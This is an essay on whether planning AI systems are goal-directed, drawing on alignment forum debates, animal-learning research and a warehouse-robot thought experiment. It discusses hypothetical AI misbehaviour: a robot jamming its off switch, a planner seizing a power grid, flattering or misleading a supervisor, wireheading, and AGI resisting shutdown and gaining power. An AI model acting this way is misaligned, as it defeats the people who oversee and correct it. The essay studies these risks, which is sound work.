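Shimi revised his position in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* (2021), where he disowned the suggestion that mental states do not exist or that researchers should ignore what they know about a system's internals. He argued that people who discuss goal-directedness care about a certain range of behaviours, but that nobody can yet say whether a given behaviour belongs to it. He thought that describing this range would help even those who want a structural definition, since they would have to choose a structure that leads to the right behaviour. He wrote that the main way he could be wrong is if nobody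 can describe the range formally.

One reader objected that a goal-directed system could temporarily act in any way it was physically capable of, for instance to deceive people. Shimi replied that the system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it. That is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it is little help to someone who has to decide now whether to switch the system on.

The two approaches may agree about most real systems. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* conjectures that an agent that behaves in a goal-directed way will also contain an explicit goal and a process that optimises for it, if its goals are complicated enough and its environments varied enough. The conjecture would fail if a large collection of rules of thumb could achieve complicated goals just as reliably.

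### Rats, levers and habits

Psychologists debated the internal causes of goal-directed behaviour long before anyone built a planning robot. In the first half of the twentieth century, Clark Hull and others held that animals act on learned associations between situations and responses, while Edward Tolman and others thought that animals anticipate and compare the outcomes of their actions. Researchers now think that animals do both. Solway and Botvinick, in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*, give the definition that is now standard in research on animal learning. A decision is goal-directed if the animal bases it directly on predictions about the outcomes of its actions and on how much it values those outcomes. In a planner, the world model predicts the outcomes and the value function evaluates them.

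An experiment called outcome devaluation tests whether an animal is using both kinds of knowledge. A hungry rat learns to press a lever to get a food pellet from a tray. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with illness. Finally, they give the rat the lever again and count how often it presses. No pellets arrive during this test, so the rat cannot learn from it that pressing now produces something it doesn't want. If it presses less, it must have connected the lever with the pellet and the pellet with its new value.

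After moderate training, rats press much less once the pellets have lost their value. After extensive training they press about as often as before, and psychologists call such behaviour habitual. But rats that have learned two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Somewhat weaker evidence suggests that visits to the food tray, the last step before the reward, also remain sensitive. Brain damage can also produce either pattern. Rats that lack normal dopamine input to the dorsolateral striatum never seem to form the habit, while damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation.

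*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explained this pattern with a model that has two kinds of reinforcement learning. One is a tree search, which predicts the consequences of each action step by step and adds up their value. The other stores a cached value, a single number for each action, without recording which outcome the number came from. When the pellet loses its value, the tree search immediately gives pressing the lever a lower score, but the cached number stays the same until the rat has new experience of pressing it.

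Each system also estimates how uncertain its own values are, and the more certain one supplies the value of each action. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, so it is in control early on, but each step of the search introduces some error. The cache learns slowly but involves almost no calculation, so after long training it becomes more certain than tree search about the value of pressing the lever. Evaluating a visit to the food tray takes one fewer step, so tree search remains more certain about that action. In the task with two actions and two foods, the rat's experience is spread more thinly, which increases the cache's uncertainty more than the tree search's.

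Daw and colleagues thus linked goal-directed behaviour with model-based control, in which an agent plans with a world model, and habits with model-free control. Sutton and Barto draw the same comparison in their widely used textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. They describe goal-directed behaviour as controlled by knowledge of the value of goals and of how actions lead to consequences, and habits as responses triggered more or less automatically by the right stimulus. After reading this passage, Shimi asked in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* whether it was what alignment researchers had been looking for.

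### Devaluing the parcel

An engineer can run the devaluation test in the warehouse. Away from the junction, she repeatedly puts the parcel into the planning robot's gripper without giving any reward, until the value function scores "parcel in the gripper" at 0. She then switches off learning and returns the robot to the junction. The world model still predicts that corridor C leads to the parcel, but the plan's score is now 0.9⁵ × 0 = 0, so the robot doesn't take corridor C. After the same treatment, the robot with the table of rules still drives down corridor C, because its table contains no values that could change. The robot with four learned numbers also drives down corridor C, because its number for that corridor is still 0.59 and only new experience of the corridor would lower it.

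So far the results match what the animal researchers' distinction predicts. But the planner has to go somewhere, and the best remaining score is 0.39, for corridor B, which leads to the loading bay, so it drives there. The loading bay was worth 0.48 only because it was seven steps from the parcel, and the value function learned this value while the parcel was still worth having.

The learned value function is a cache. The planner responds to the parcel's new value in plans that end with the parcel, but it relies on stored values for everything beyond the end of a plan, as a rat with a habit does. Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, note that planning often combines search with cached values, because looking up a value partway through takes less computation than searching further. Most planners are thus partly model-free. If the test for goal-directedness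 is sensitivity to the current value of the goal, a planner passes it only to the extent that it looks ahead or has had time to relearn its values.

A robot can also pass the test without planning at all. Suppose it stores, for each corridor c and each state s, a number M(c, s), the discounted number of times it expects to be in state s after choosing that corridor. It scores a corridor by combining these numbers with the current reward R(s) of each state:

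V(c) = Σₛ M(c, s) R(s)

Researchers call the stored numbers a successor representation. If only the parcel carries a reward, the relevant stored number for corridor C is 0.59, so the corridor scores 0.59 × 1 before the devaluation and 0.59 × 0 after it. The other three corridors' scores also fall to 0, so this robot has no reason to visit the loading bay. It does better on the test than the planner. It does worse when somebody moves the parcel to corridor A, because its stored numbers still describe the old layout.

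Collins and Cockburn give the successor representation as one of several ways model-free learning can look like planning. A model-based agent can also look habitual, because it has to identify its goal, find a path to it in its model and carry out the plan. If any of these steps goes wrong, it may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, and an experimenter will conclude that it has a habit. In studies of people, goal-directed responses tend to correlate with measures of model-based control, but researchers have struggled to find the corresponding link between habits and model-free control. In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) attribute part of this difficulty to psychologists' lack of a positive definition of habits. Psychologists infer a habit from the absence of a response to devaluation, and that inference is controversial.

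### Goal-directed agents without a world model

In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues draw the line between habitual and goal-directed behaviour differently, proposing that habits involve no values at all. On their account, an animal forms a habit by repeating an action in the same situation, whether or not the action was rewarded. They simulated an agent choosing between one action that was rewarded half the time and another that never was, then swapped the reward probabilities after 1,000 trials. The part of the agent that tracked values soon preferred the second action, but the habit part kept favouring the first until the agent had chosen the second consistently for some time.

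Model-based and model-free agents both estimate expected reward, so Miller and colleagues suggest that both may be forms of goal-directed control. They cite brain studies in which the two kinds of learning use largely the same circuits, most of which other experiments link to goal-directed behaviour. If they are right, the robot with four learned numbers is goal-directed, like the planner, and only the robot with the table acts from habit. Discover's *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?* reports that the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska go further, arguing that even heavily practised behaviour remains sensitive to its rewards and that habits are as goal-driven as any other behaviour.

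Rohin Shah reached a similar conclusion about AI in his reply to Shimi's question. He agreed that model-based agents are typically goal-directed, because they search a world model for a course of action that leads to high reward. But he thought powerful model-free agents usually are too, and gave as examples OpenAI Five, AlphaStar (a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II) and AlphaZero without its tree search. He saw a smooth spectrum from habitual to goal-directed cognition, with no dividing point. He even considered an agent that gets out of mazes by always following the right-hand wall to be somewhat goal-directed, although that rule is hard-coded and the agent has no model of anything.

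Ngo disagreed about two of the same programs, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. He thought they were probably competent at what their designers wanted without understanding what that was or how their actions would help achieve it. In his terms, they had design objectives but no goals of their own. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Shah started from whether a goal predicts what an agent does and Ngo from how the agent thinks. It is also partly factual, because a network trained without a world model may have learned to plan anyway, as researchers have found in some cases.

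None of this directly undermines Byrnes's claim. He needs planning to be sufficient for goal-directedness, and the wall-follower and OpenAI Five show at most that planning isn't necessary. The robot on its way to the loading bay is more of a problem for him, because it is a planner and the parcel's current value no longer explains the robot's behaviour.

### The program that wanted its queen out

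A system can also appear to have a goal that none of its components contains. Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could usually expect to chase that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program amounted to a statement that the queen should come out early. Dennett called such features emergent properties of the computations the engineers wrote. His story counts against the idea that a system's goals must be explicit parts of it, since the designer's description worked well in practice.

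Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways a program could come to bring its queen out early. It might consider its pieces from least to most valuable and reject any move that was not aggressive enough. Aggressive moves are rare in the opening, so it would reject one piece after another until it reached the queen. Alternatively, it might have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents would exploit until only the queen could protect its knights. In that case, Cummins observes, getting the queen out is really the opponent's goal.

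Cummins concluded that the program does not think it should bring its queen out, even if that description predicts its moves well. If the program merely carried out an instruction to deploy its queen early, the instruction would still not be a belief, just as a rubber band does not believe it should stretch when someone pulls it. Cummins held that a system must represent a belief and be able to reason from it and revise it in light of evidence. Dennett did not require this, because he thought that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance.

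The same thing can happen in a planner with an explicit objective. Suppose the warehouse robot's world model overestimates how long forklifts block a corridor. The robot will make long detours around them, and the staff will learn to predict its route by assuming it wants to avoid forklifts. But an engineer who checked the value function would find no penalty for being near one.

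## The argument that planners are goal-directed by design

Byrnes said in one sentence that the AGI he had in mind would be goal-directed by design. The full reasoning behind this claim might run as follows.

1. A system that picks actions by predicting their results and scoring those results against an internal standard is goal-directed.
2. A planner with a world model and a value function does this by construction.
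3. So such a planner is goal-directed.
4. Once we know this, asking what goal-directedness is has no further use for this system.

Step 3 follows from premises 1 and 2. Premise 2 is true of the warehouse robot, but other planners may act partly on learned reflexes that bypass the search, so we need experiments to tell how well it describes a real system. Premises 1 and 4 depend on what goal-directedness is and why people want to know whether a system has it, so we can test them on cases.

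The idea behind premise 1 was familiar before Byrnes wrote. In the comments on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a reader told Shimi that people were well aware that model-based reinforcement learning implies agency, and that safety papers often use it as a simplifying assumption for that reason. The reader also cautioned that how well we can describe a system as an agent is a different question from what its programmers intended.

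Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* started from a similar intuition, that an agent is goal-directed if it searches over actions and chooses the one that best achieves some measure of "goodness". But Shah concluded that such a search is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for goal-directedness. He thought it unnecessary because many humans are goal-directed without having a goal built into their brains that they use to choose actions. Byrnes, who believes the brain has something like a value function, might dispute that example, but Byrnes's argument only requires search to be sufficient.

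### Choosing actions by their first letter

Shah's exception was the agent that selects actions beginning with the letter "A". A warehouse robot of this kind might have the commands "advance", "reverse", "turn" and "wait". It would go through the list, give 1 point to any command that starts with A and 0 to the others, and advance until it hit a wall. Hubinger and colleagues' definition arguably counts the robot as an optimiser, since it searches through possible outputs for one that scores high on an explicit objective. Shah's own definition excludes it, but only because he explicitly ruled out goals of this kind. The definition from animal learning also excludes it, because the robot doesn't predict outcomes.

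A defender of premise 1 can give the same answer as the animal researchers. The premise is about systems that score the predicted results of their actions, and this robot scores only the actions' names. One of Shah's readers proposed a more general repair, requiring that the measure of goodness not depend on how the system represents its options. The robot fails this test because it stops choosing "advance" if an engineer renames it "go forward", although the command would still move the wheels the same way.

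The repair is harder to apply to Byrnes's AGI than to this robot. The AGI's value function scores concepts in its world model, so the scores also depend on how the AGI represents things, and they may shift when it learns to think about the world differently. The defender would have to add that these concepts, unlike the first letter of a command, stand for something outside the system. That addition seems reasonable, but it is already a partial theory of what can count as a goal.

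### A route finder that does not act

A route finder searches for the shortest path and prints it. One standard method, Dijkstra's algorithm, starts from the driver's location and records the shortest distance it has found to each junction. It repeatedly takes the nearest unvisited junction and checks whether going through it gives a shorter route to its neighbours. When it reaches the destination, it has the shortest route. *Goal directedness*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, mentions this algorithm as one that could generate plans for a system with an explicit goal.

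The route finder is an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But it isn't persistent in the sense philosophers took from cybernetics, because it does nothing if the driver ignores the route. The defender can point out that premise 1 is about systems that pick actions, and that the route finder only picks a line on a map. Connecting it to an engine and a steering wheel would make the combination goal-directed without changing the search, so on this view the whole vehicle has the goal, not the algorithm.

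But being unable to act doesn't show that a system lacks goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat goal-directedness and "affordances", the range of actions open to a system, as separate components of agency. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world at all. Such a person can still want things. A better reason for excluding the route finder is that it ranks routes by length but doesn't rank what happens afterwards, such as whether the driver arrives.

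### Looking one step ahead

Suppose the warehouse robot predicts only the result of its next step. If it scores each step only by the reward that step earns, all four corridors score 0 and it has no basis for choosing. If it also uses its value function, a step into corridor C leaves it four steps from the parcel, for a score of 0.9 × 0.9⁴, or 0.59. A step into any other corridor leaves it six steps away, one back to the junction and five down corridor C, for a score of 0.9 × 0.9⁶, or 0.48. The robot enters corridor C, repeats the calculation after every step, and reaches the parcel.

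This robot satisfies premise 1, and as long as its value function is accurate, it behaves just like the robot that plans five steps ahead, but the devaluation test distinguishes them. After the engineer has taught the value function that a parcel in the gripper is worth nothing, the five-step planner no longer enters corridor C. The one-step planner still does, because its stored values for places along the corridor haven't changed. The parcel's new value affects its choice only when the gripper is one step away, where waiting scores higher than picking up the parcel or turning back. It therefore stops just short of the parcel and stays there, and by the animal researchers' standard, most of its journey was habit.

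A defender can reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that this robot has some. That is fair, but it makes premise 1 easy to satisfy. A heating controller could predict a room's temperature one minute from now with the heater on and with it off, then choose the setting that brings the room closer to 20°C. The controller is goal-directed by design under premise 1, and perhaps in the everyday sense too, but nobody expects it to resist being switched off.

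### Acting on a supervisor's approval

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed building approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its supervisor would rate each action if she considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the warehouse robot considers jamming its own off switch so that nobody can interrupt a delivery. A planner that scores plans by parcels delivered may rate this highly, but an approval-directed planner gives it a low score because the supervisor would object.

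*Abstract approval-direction* suggests that this makes some safe behaviour "almost immediate", such as following a user's instructions even when the system thinks it has a better idea. It also questions whether researchers who build such agents need a better understanding of rational agency. A proof that the system chooses the actions with the highest approval score would give about as much confidence as a proof that it maximises an appropriate utility function. A theory of rational agency is unnecessary here because the designers can specify how the agent should choose without one, whereas Byrnes thought it was unnecessary for his AGI because the AGI would clearly have goals.

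Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, an approval-directed planner is an optimiser. Shah, however, at first held that an agent is not itself goal-directed if it shows goal-directed behaviour only because it looks to another agent. On this view, if the supervisor stops caring about parcels and wants the floor swept, the robot starts sweeping, so it was never really directed at parcels. A reader asked in what sense "do what this other agent likes" is not a goal, and thought excluding it would be arbitrary. Shah later agreed that he would no longer call such agents "not goal-directed", but he still thought the distinction important.

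Premise 1 therefore holds in this case, but only if "results" includes a hypothetical rating. Nothing the robot does to its supervisor can raise the rating she would give on reflection. If engineers instead have the planner maximise the ratings she actually enters, it has something in the world to bring about, and flattering or misleading her may be the easiest way to do so. The two planners can have the same parts and run the same kind of search, and differ only in which rating the score represents. Even the first may be unsafe, because a thorough search for highly rated actions may find ones whose ratings it has overestimated.

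### A planner that is wrong about the world

In *Focus* (2020), Shimi argued that a system can be bad at achieving its goal and still be fully directed at it. AlphaGo consistently loses to AlphaZero, but it is no less directed at winning than when it plays a weaker opponent.

Shimi set out to measure how hard a system tries to reach a goal, which he called its focus. He defined a goal as a set of states, with a reward of 1 in those states and 0 everywhere else. He then considered all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce from this reward, including those of half-trained agents. The closer the system's own policy is to one of these, the greater its focus on the goal. Shimi saw that he had to require a minimum amount of training, because otherwise one could start training from any policy and stop immediately, and every policy would count as fully focused on every goal. Every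 system also gets the highest score on a goal that includes all possible states, so he wanted to discount trivial goals.

Suppose the warehouse robot's world model swaps corridors A and C. The robot predicts that corridor A leads to the parcel, so it drives to the dead end. An engineer who knows about the mistake can predict this from the goal of fetching the parcel, but a visitor who doesn't might conclude that the robot's goal is to reach the dead end. One of Shimi's readers suggested that the issue here is knowledge as much as competence. If a system can't learn the rules of a game, knowing that its goal is to win lets us predict little except that it will keep playing. Shah agreed that a model-based agent would be less goal-directed if it failed to update its model when its environment changed.

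If its world model is bad enough, a planner can be goal-directed by the structural definition but not by the behavioural one. A planner whose world model outputs noise still compares predicted results and picks the highest score, so it satisfies premise 1 and Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But attributing an ordinary goal to it doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. Such a planner is plausible, since Byrnes expected his AGI's world model, value function and planner to start from random weights and learn everything from scratch. At the start of training, that system would have every part of the architecture in place, but its behaviour would be meaningless.

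The defender could insist that the newborn planner is trying and failing, but it seems better to concede that premise 1 requires a reasonably accurate world model. Byrnes can easily concede this, because anything that deserves to be called AGI has learned a great deal about the world. But then the planner is goal-directed because of both its design and its training, so inspecting the design is not enough to show that it is goal-directed.

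Premise 1 is plausible once we add that the standard must concern something beyond the labels of the system's own options, that the system must act, and that its predictions must be good enough to guide its actions. These additions aren't especially controversial, but each partly answers the question of what goal-directedness is, which we can now set aside according to premise 4.

### What arguments about risk require

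The argument about the coffee-fetching robot holds only if the robot's goal meets three conditions. The goal has to concern the world, so that being switched off would interfere with it. It has to reach far enough ahead for the lost time to matter. The robot also has to prefer its current goal to whatever people would replace it with. The heating controller plans, but its goal extends only one minute into the future. An approval-directed planner may plan years ahead and still let its supervisor change its task.

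In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes assumes that the AGI makes foresighted, strategic plans, but he does not expect planning alone to make it resist being switched off. To explain that resistance, he also assumes that its value function will at least sometimes differ from what people want in a way that makes the AGI avoid shutdown, protect its goals from change, copy itself and gain power.

Byrnes makes this further assumption because he thinks most possible value functions would have these effects, an idea known as instrumental convergence. He suggests that a word picked at random from the dictionary will probably name something an AI could in principle make more of, or make more certain, without limit. He also imagines a programmer who wants climate change solved and wants an AGI to do whatever the programmer wants. If training goes slightly wrong, the AGI may want to solve climate change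 for its own sake, and will then have a reason to carry on even if the programmer tells it to stop. These claims are about the contents of value functions, so they could be false of a particular planner, and one would have to examine its value function to find out.

Later in 2021, Byrnes explained how two planners could differ in this respect by distinguishing preferences over future states from other kinds of preferences (*Consequentialism & corrigibility*). An agent with only the first kind chooses between plans by what the world will be like after the plan is finished, typically long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. For example, a restaurant customer might keep paying to swap pizzas until he has the one he started with. He has wasted his money if he cares only about which pizza he gets, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run back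 and forth.

Byrnes used the distinction to sketch a planner that people could switch off. The planner aims to make paperclips, and it scores each plan on how well it fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. It then combines the two scores, perhaps as a weighted average. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

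| Plan | Paperclips | Humans remain in control | Equal weights | 90% weight on paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a factory with permission | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Take over the electricity grid | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Do nothing | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The planner asks for permission when the weights are equal and seizes the grid when paperclips have 90% of the weight. The world model, the search and the two questions are the same in both cases. Both versions are goal-directed under premises 1 to 3, so we can't use goal-directedness to decide which one to worry about.

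The second question matters because a ranking of final outcomes can't express it. Humans could "ultimately wind up in control" even if an AI took all their power away now and gave it back much later. Byrnes argued that the planner also wouldn't choose to remove its concern for human control, because any plan to do so would score badly on that concern. But he called it a hard and open question how an AI would learn such a concept and apply it in strange situations. He also accepted that an AI caring only about future states will be better at bringing them about.

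One of his readers also pointed out that earlier technical work on switching AI systems off already used utility functions defined over whole histories, so the distinction was less novel than Byrnes had implied. Another thought the proposal was too abstract to assess and told him to write it out mathematically for a toy environment. Byrnes was defending a mixture of preferences that included long-term ones. He has since added that there are very good reasons to expect powerful AGI to act on preferences about the distant future, and he criticises people who think anyone can build an AGI that never does.

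Premise 4 is therefore true in the narrow sense that once we agree a planner is goal-directed, there is no point in debating whether it is. But researchers wanted to understand goal-directedness because they hoped to predict which systems will resist correction, and knowing a planner's architecture helps very little with that. Byrnes's essay is consistent with this narrow reading, because after calling the discussion moot he wrote mostly about how the value function might go wrong.

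### Keeping the world model without the objective

If a planner is goal-directed because it scores predictions, engineers could try to build a system that makes predictions without scoring them. Byrnes once suggested an oracle that would take a question, work through its world model for a fixed number of computing steps, and output its best guess. It would not model the effects of giving that answer. He argued that it therefore could not deceive or manipulate people, since doing so requires predicting how they will react. How to build such an oracle was an open question. It would also struggle with questions whose answers depend on what it says, such as whether there will be a run on a bank after it publishes a forecast of one.

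The machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a design they call Scientist AI. In the 2025 version, a world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. They define a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to fit its data has no such preference, but one that artificially gives one class twice as much weight does. By this definition, the warehouse robot is goal-directed because of its value function, and its world model alone would not be goal-directed.

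One objection is that a system trained to predict accurately has accuracy as its goal, and might pursue it by making the world easier to predict. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this through training. Their predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and nobody rewards it, adjusts it or selects one version over another because of what happened after it gave an answer. They call this consequence invariance. Unlike Byrnes's oracle, the predictor is allowed to forecast the effects of its own answers, but training gives it no incentive to prefer some effects to others. They also record most text as a claim that somebody made, so that the system learns to explain what people say and want instead of imitating them.

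They argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their central result is the bound

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most R times C. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in ten million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny and C is small, but they have not measured either for a real system, so confidence in the bound depends on how strong those two arguments are.

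The design is also unfinished. The paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but gives no complete algorithm for it. Its guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, released the work in July 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the work a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. LawZero still describes the Scientist AI on its *Research* page as something it is building.

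A finished predictor could easily become part of a planner. A short script could ask it how likely the robot is to have the parcel after driving to the end of each of the four corridors, then steer the robot down the corridor with the highest probability. Premise 1 would apply to the combination, although the predictor itself would be unchanged. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could do this on a larger scale by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding back the results. They want any goals kept in separate code that people can inspect, with a guardrail that withholds answers when the predicted risk of harm is too high. A by-design argument might be strongest for a system like that, because anyone could read the goal in the script.

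Other researchers keep the planning and change the objective. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* explores planners that avoid utility functions, on the hypothesis that an AGI must not aim to maximise any function that evaluates the state or history of the world. Such an agent presumably still has some standard for choosing its actions, so premise 1 may well apply to it. But arguments that assume it will maximise its objective would not apply.

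### Why people may build planners anyway

Shah did not think that intelligence logically requires goals, but he expected people to build goal-directed AI by default, mostly for economic reasons. People have goals and want help achieving them. That requires only that the person and the AI together be goal-directed. For example, someone could tell an AI each morning what to do, and the AI could plan no further than that evening. Shah thought this could be very useful, though probably still unsafe if the AI was powerful enough. But once an AI is much more intelligent than its user, it becomes efficient to leave most decisions to the AI.

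Another economic reason is that pursuing a goal can lead to solutions that nobody has thought of. Shah's example is the 37th move in one of AlphaGo's games, and he called goal-directed behaviour one of the few known ways for AI to exceed human performance. This seems the strongest of his reasons. It applies directly to planners, because a search can find a good plan that no one has carried out, whereas a system that imitates people has to rely on what they have done.

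Shah gave less weight to other arguments. Reinforcement learning is meant to produce agents that maximise reward, but the agents he knew of mostly repeated what had worked in training. Humans are intelligent and goal-directed, but he considered that a sample of one. Some people argue that a goal makes an AI more predictable, much as we can predict that Magnus Carlsen will win a chess game without knowing his moves. Shah found it odd to build a dangerous system in order to predict the danger better. He added that engineers usually know far more about a system than its goal, and can use that knowledge to make better predictions.

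Competition could push people towards planners even if they would rather not build them. One of Shah's readers argued that some people will build goal-directed AI to get what they want, and that the most obvious defence for everyone else is to build their own. If nobody knows how to specify the right goals by then, these systems may steer the future towards the wrong ones. Shah agreed but thought the argument left room for solutions besides working out how to align a goal-directed AI. Another reader guessed that AI systems that are not primarily goal-directed could defend well against those that are, especially with a head start.

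Bengio and colleagues describe similar pressures from commercial rivalry and national security. They cite an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI would have a present value of around 10 quadrillion dollars, far more than anyone has invested in it. They think only global coordination can end this race, and they hope that a safe system with many of the same benefits would make it easier to agree on rules. They expect critics to object that any competitive AI must run experiments, look things up and use tools. They propose that the surrounding code do these things while the predictor stays unchanged. LawZero says it is now researching agentic extensions of the system.

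## What a planner's goal is: reward, value function or outcome

Someone who accepts that the warehouse planner has a goal can still be wrong about what it is. The goal might be the event that the reward function rewards, the predicted states that the value function scores highly, or the outcome that the robot reliably brings about. These may all coincide in a well-trained robot doing a familiar job. They differ when training goes slightly wrong or the warehouse changes, and researchers disagree about which to call the goal.

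### When a value function is correct

Reinforcement learning has an exact standard for judging a value function. Researchers call the discounted sum of rewards from some moment onwards the return, so the value of a state is the expected return from it, which depends partly on what the agent does next. Everything after the first reward is γ times the return from the following state, so we can rewrite the definition as a relation between neighbouring states:

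V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here r is the reward in state s, and s′ is the state that comes next. This is the Bellman equation for an agent that follows a given policy. For an agent that always acts as well as possible, the equation takes the best available action a:

V*(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV*(s′)]

The junction is five steps from the parcel, so its correct value is 0.59. Suppose the learned value function instead gives the junction 0.80 and the first step into corridor C 0.66. These values don't satisfy the equation, because 0.9 × 0.66 is 0.59, not 0.80. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train value functions, moves the junction's value part of the way towards 0.59. Moving it halfway would give about 0.70.

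### Byrnes and Demski on what the value function is

In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes argued that the value function is bound to differ from the reward function because the two take different inputs. Programmers can connect the reward function to any input, such as a button or a camera, while the value function takes concepts from the learned world model. For example, a person can dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, even though the brain's reward system could not evaluate that idea. Conversely, a pattern that someone has never conceived of might turn out to be rewarding, but they can't like it or plan to produce it until they come across it.

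The alignment researcher Abram Demski objected in the comments that nobody wants the reward and value functions to be equal. If the reward is for being high up, someone about to go down a slide has a high reward but a low value, because they will soon be at the bottom. With made-up numbers, a child at the top of the slide might earn 10 now and nothing afterwards, for a value of 10. A child who stays on a ledge half as high earns 5 at every step, for a value of 50 with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Demski considers a value function aligned with a reward function when it solves the Bellman equation for that reward function and a given world model.

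Byrnes replied that he might put on his shoes because he pictures himself eating candy ten minutes later, after a trip to the store. In that case the value function evaluates the imagined result, so he thought it should approximate the reward he will get when he eats the candy. After many such trips he might put on his shoes without picturing anything, because his brain has stored the idea that good things follow. Demski answered that even the value of the imagined trip should include what comes after it, such as the slump that follows the candy. A planner that could foresee everything and had access to the reward function could add up the rewards and would not need a separate value function.

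Byrnes accepted the correction and changed his text to compare the value function with the sum of the rewards. But he did not think an AGI could compute this sum, because it would have to predict uncertain things, such as whether a person will be pleased with its work. Demski preferred to give the agent direct access to its reward function because he thought learning one was likely to cause problems, but he admitted that hard-coding one was too.

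Byrnes explained that his "value function" plays roughly the role of a utility function, and he compared the reward function to an outsider who occasionally edits it. When the agent does something bad, the learning algorithm looks for whatever motivated the action and lowers its score. After enough edits, the agent may or may not have the right utility function. Demski found this reasonable but hoped Byrnes recognised that it was "all a big mess", because it is hard to see what evidence would eventually rule out the wrong interpretations of the reward.

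The two accounts describe the same learned scores for different purposes. Demski's gives a standard for what the scores should be, so an engineer can say that they are wrong. Byrnes's is a better guide to what the planner will do today, since a planner ranks its options by its current scores, even if those scores are wrong.

### The scanner

Suppose the robot now starts at the junction with a parcel in its gripper and has to deliver it to a dock at the end of corridor C. A scanner at the dock beeps when it reads the parcel's label. The engineers want parcels at the dock, but a beep is easier for a computer to detect, so the reward function outputs 1 when the scanner beeps and 0 otherwise.

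In training, the robot completes 200 deliveries, and the scanner beeps at every delivery and at no other time. A value function that gives 1 to "parcel at the dock" fits this experience perfectly, and so does one that gives 1 to "scanner beeped". The two functions also pass on matching discounted values to every other state, so each of the four corridors gets the same score under both.

Then a technician moves the scanner to the loading bay at the end of corridor B, two steps from the junction, and the world model updates to reflect the move.

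| Corridor | Either value function, before the move | "Parcel at the dock", after the move | "Scanner beeped", after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

A robot with the first value function takes the parcel to the dock, where nothing beeps, while a robot with the second takes it to the loading bay. The two robots have the same reward function, training history, world model and search, and they behaved identically until the technician arrived.

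By Demski's standard, the second robot has the correct value function, because its reward function rewards beeps. But the engineers would prefer the first robot, whose value function is now mistaken about future reward. If the first robot is still learning, its silent delivery brings a reward of 0 where the value function predicted 1, and an update of half the difference cuts the score of "parcel at the dock" to 0.5. Unless the engineers fix the reward function or switch off learning, the robot would gradually learn to stop valuing the outcome they want.

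No number of ordinary deliveries would have shown which value function the robot had. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that an agent's behaviour does not determine its reward function, and similarly, the rewards here do not determine the value function. Unlike an outside observer, the engineers can test for the difference by moving the scanner before the robot goes to work. But they have to think of that test, and "parcel at the dock" and "scanner beeped" are only two of the many descriptions that fit the 200 deliveries.

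### Why the value function and the reward drift apart

Byrnes calls problems like the scanner one ambiguity in the reward signals. In one of his examples, an AI gets a negative reward for lying, but people only penalise the lies they discover. "Lying is bad" and "getting caught lying is bad" then fit the reward history equally well. A value function that scores receiving reward itself fits any possible reward history. An agent with that value function would have a reason to seize control of its reward signal, which researchers call wireheading.

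A second reason is that a learning algorithm has to guess what caused a reward, and it can guess wrong. Byrnes compares this to superstition and retells the story of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies on a date, took them for love and later found that she was coming down with the flu. The warehouse robot might make its first few deliveries with a forklift nearby, and its value function could then score forklifts highly. More experience would normally correct this, but only if the robot sometimes delivers parcels without a forklift nearby. Byrnes notes that the agent has no reason to avoid such errors, because this guesswork is how it gets its motivation.

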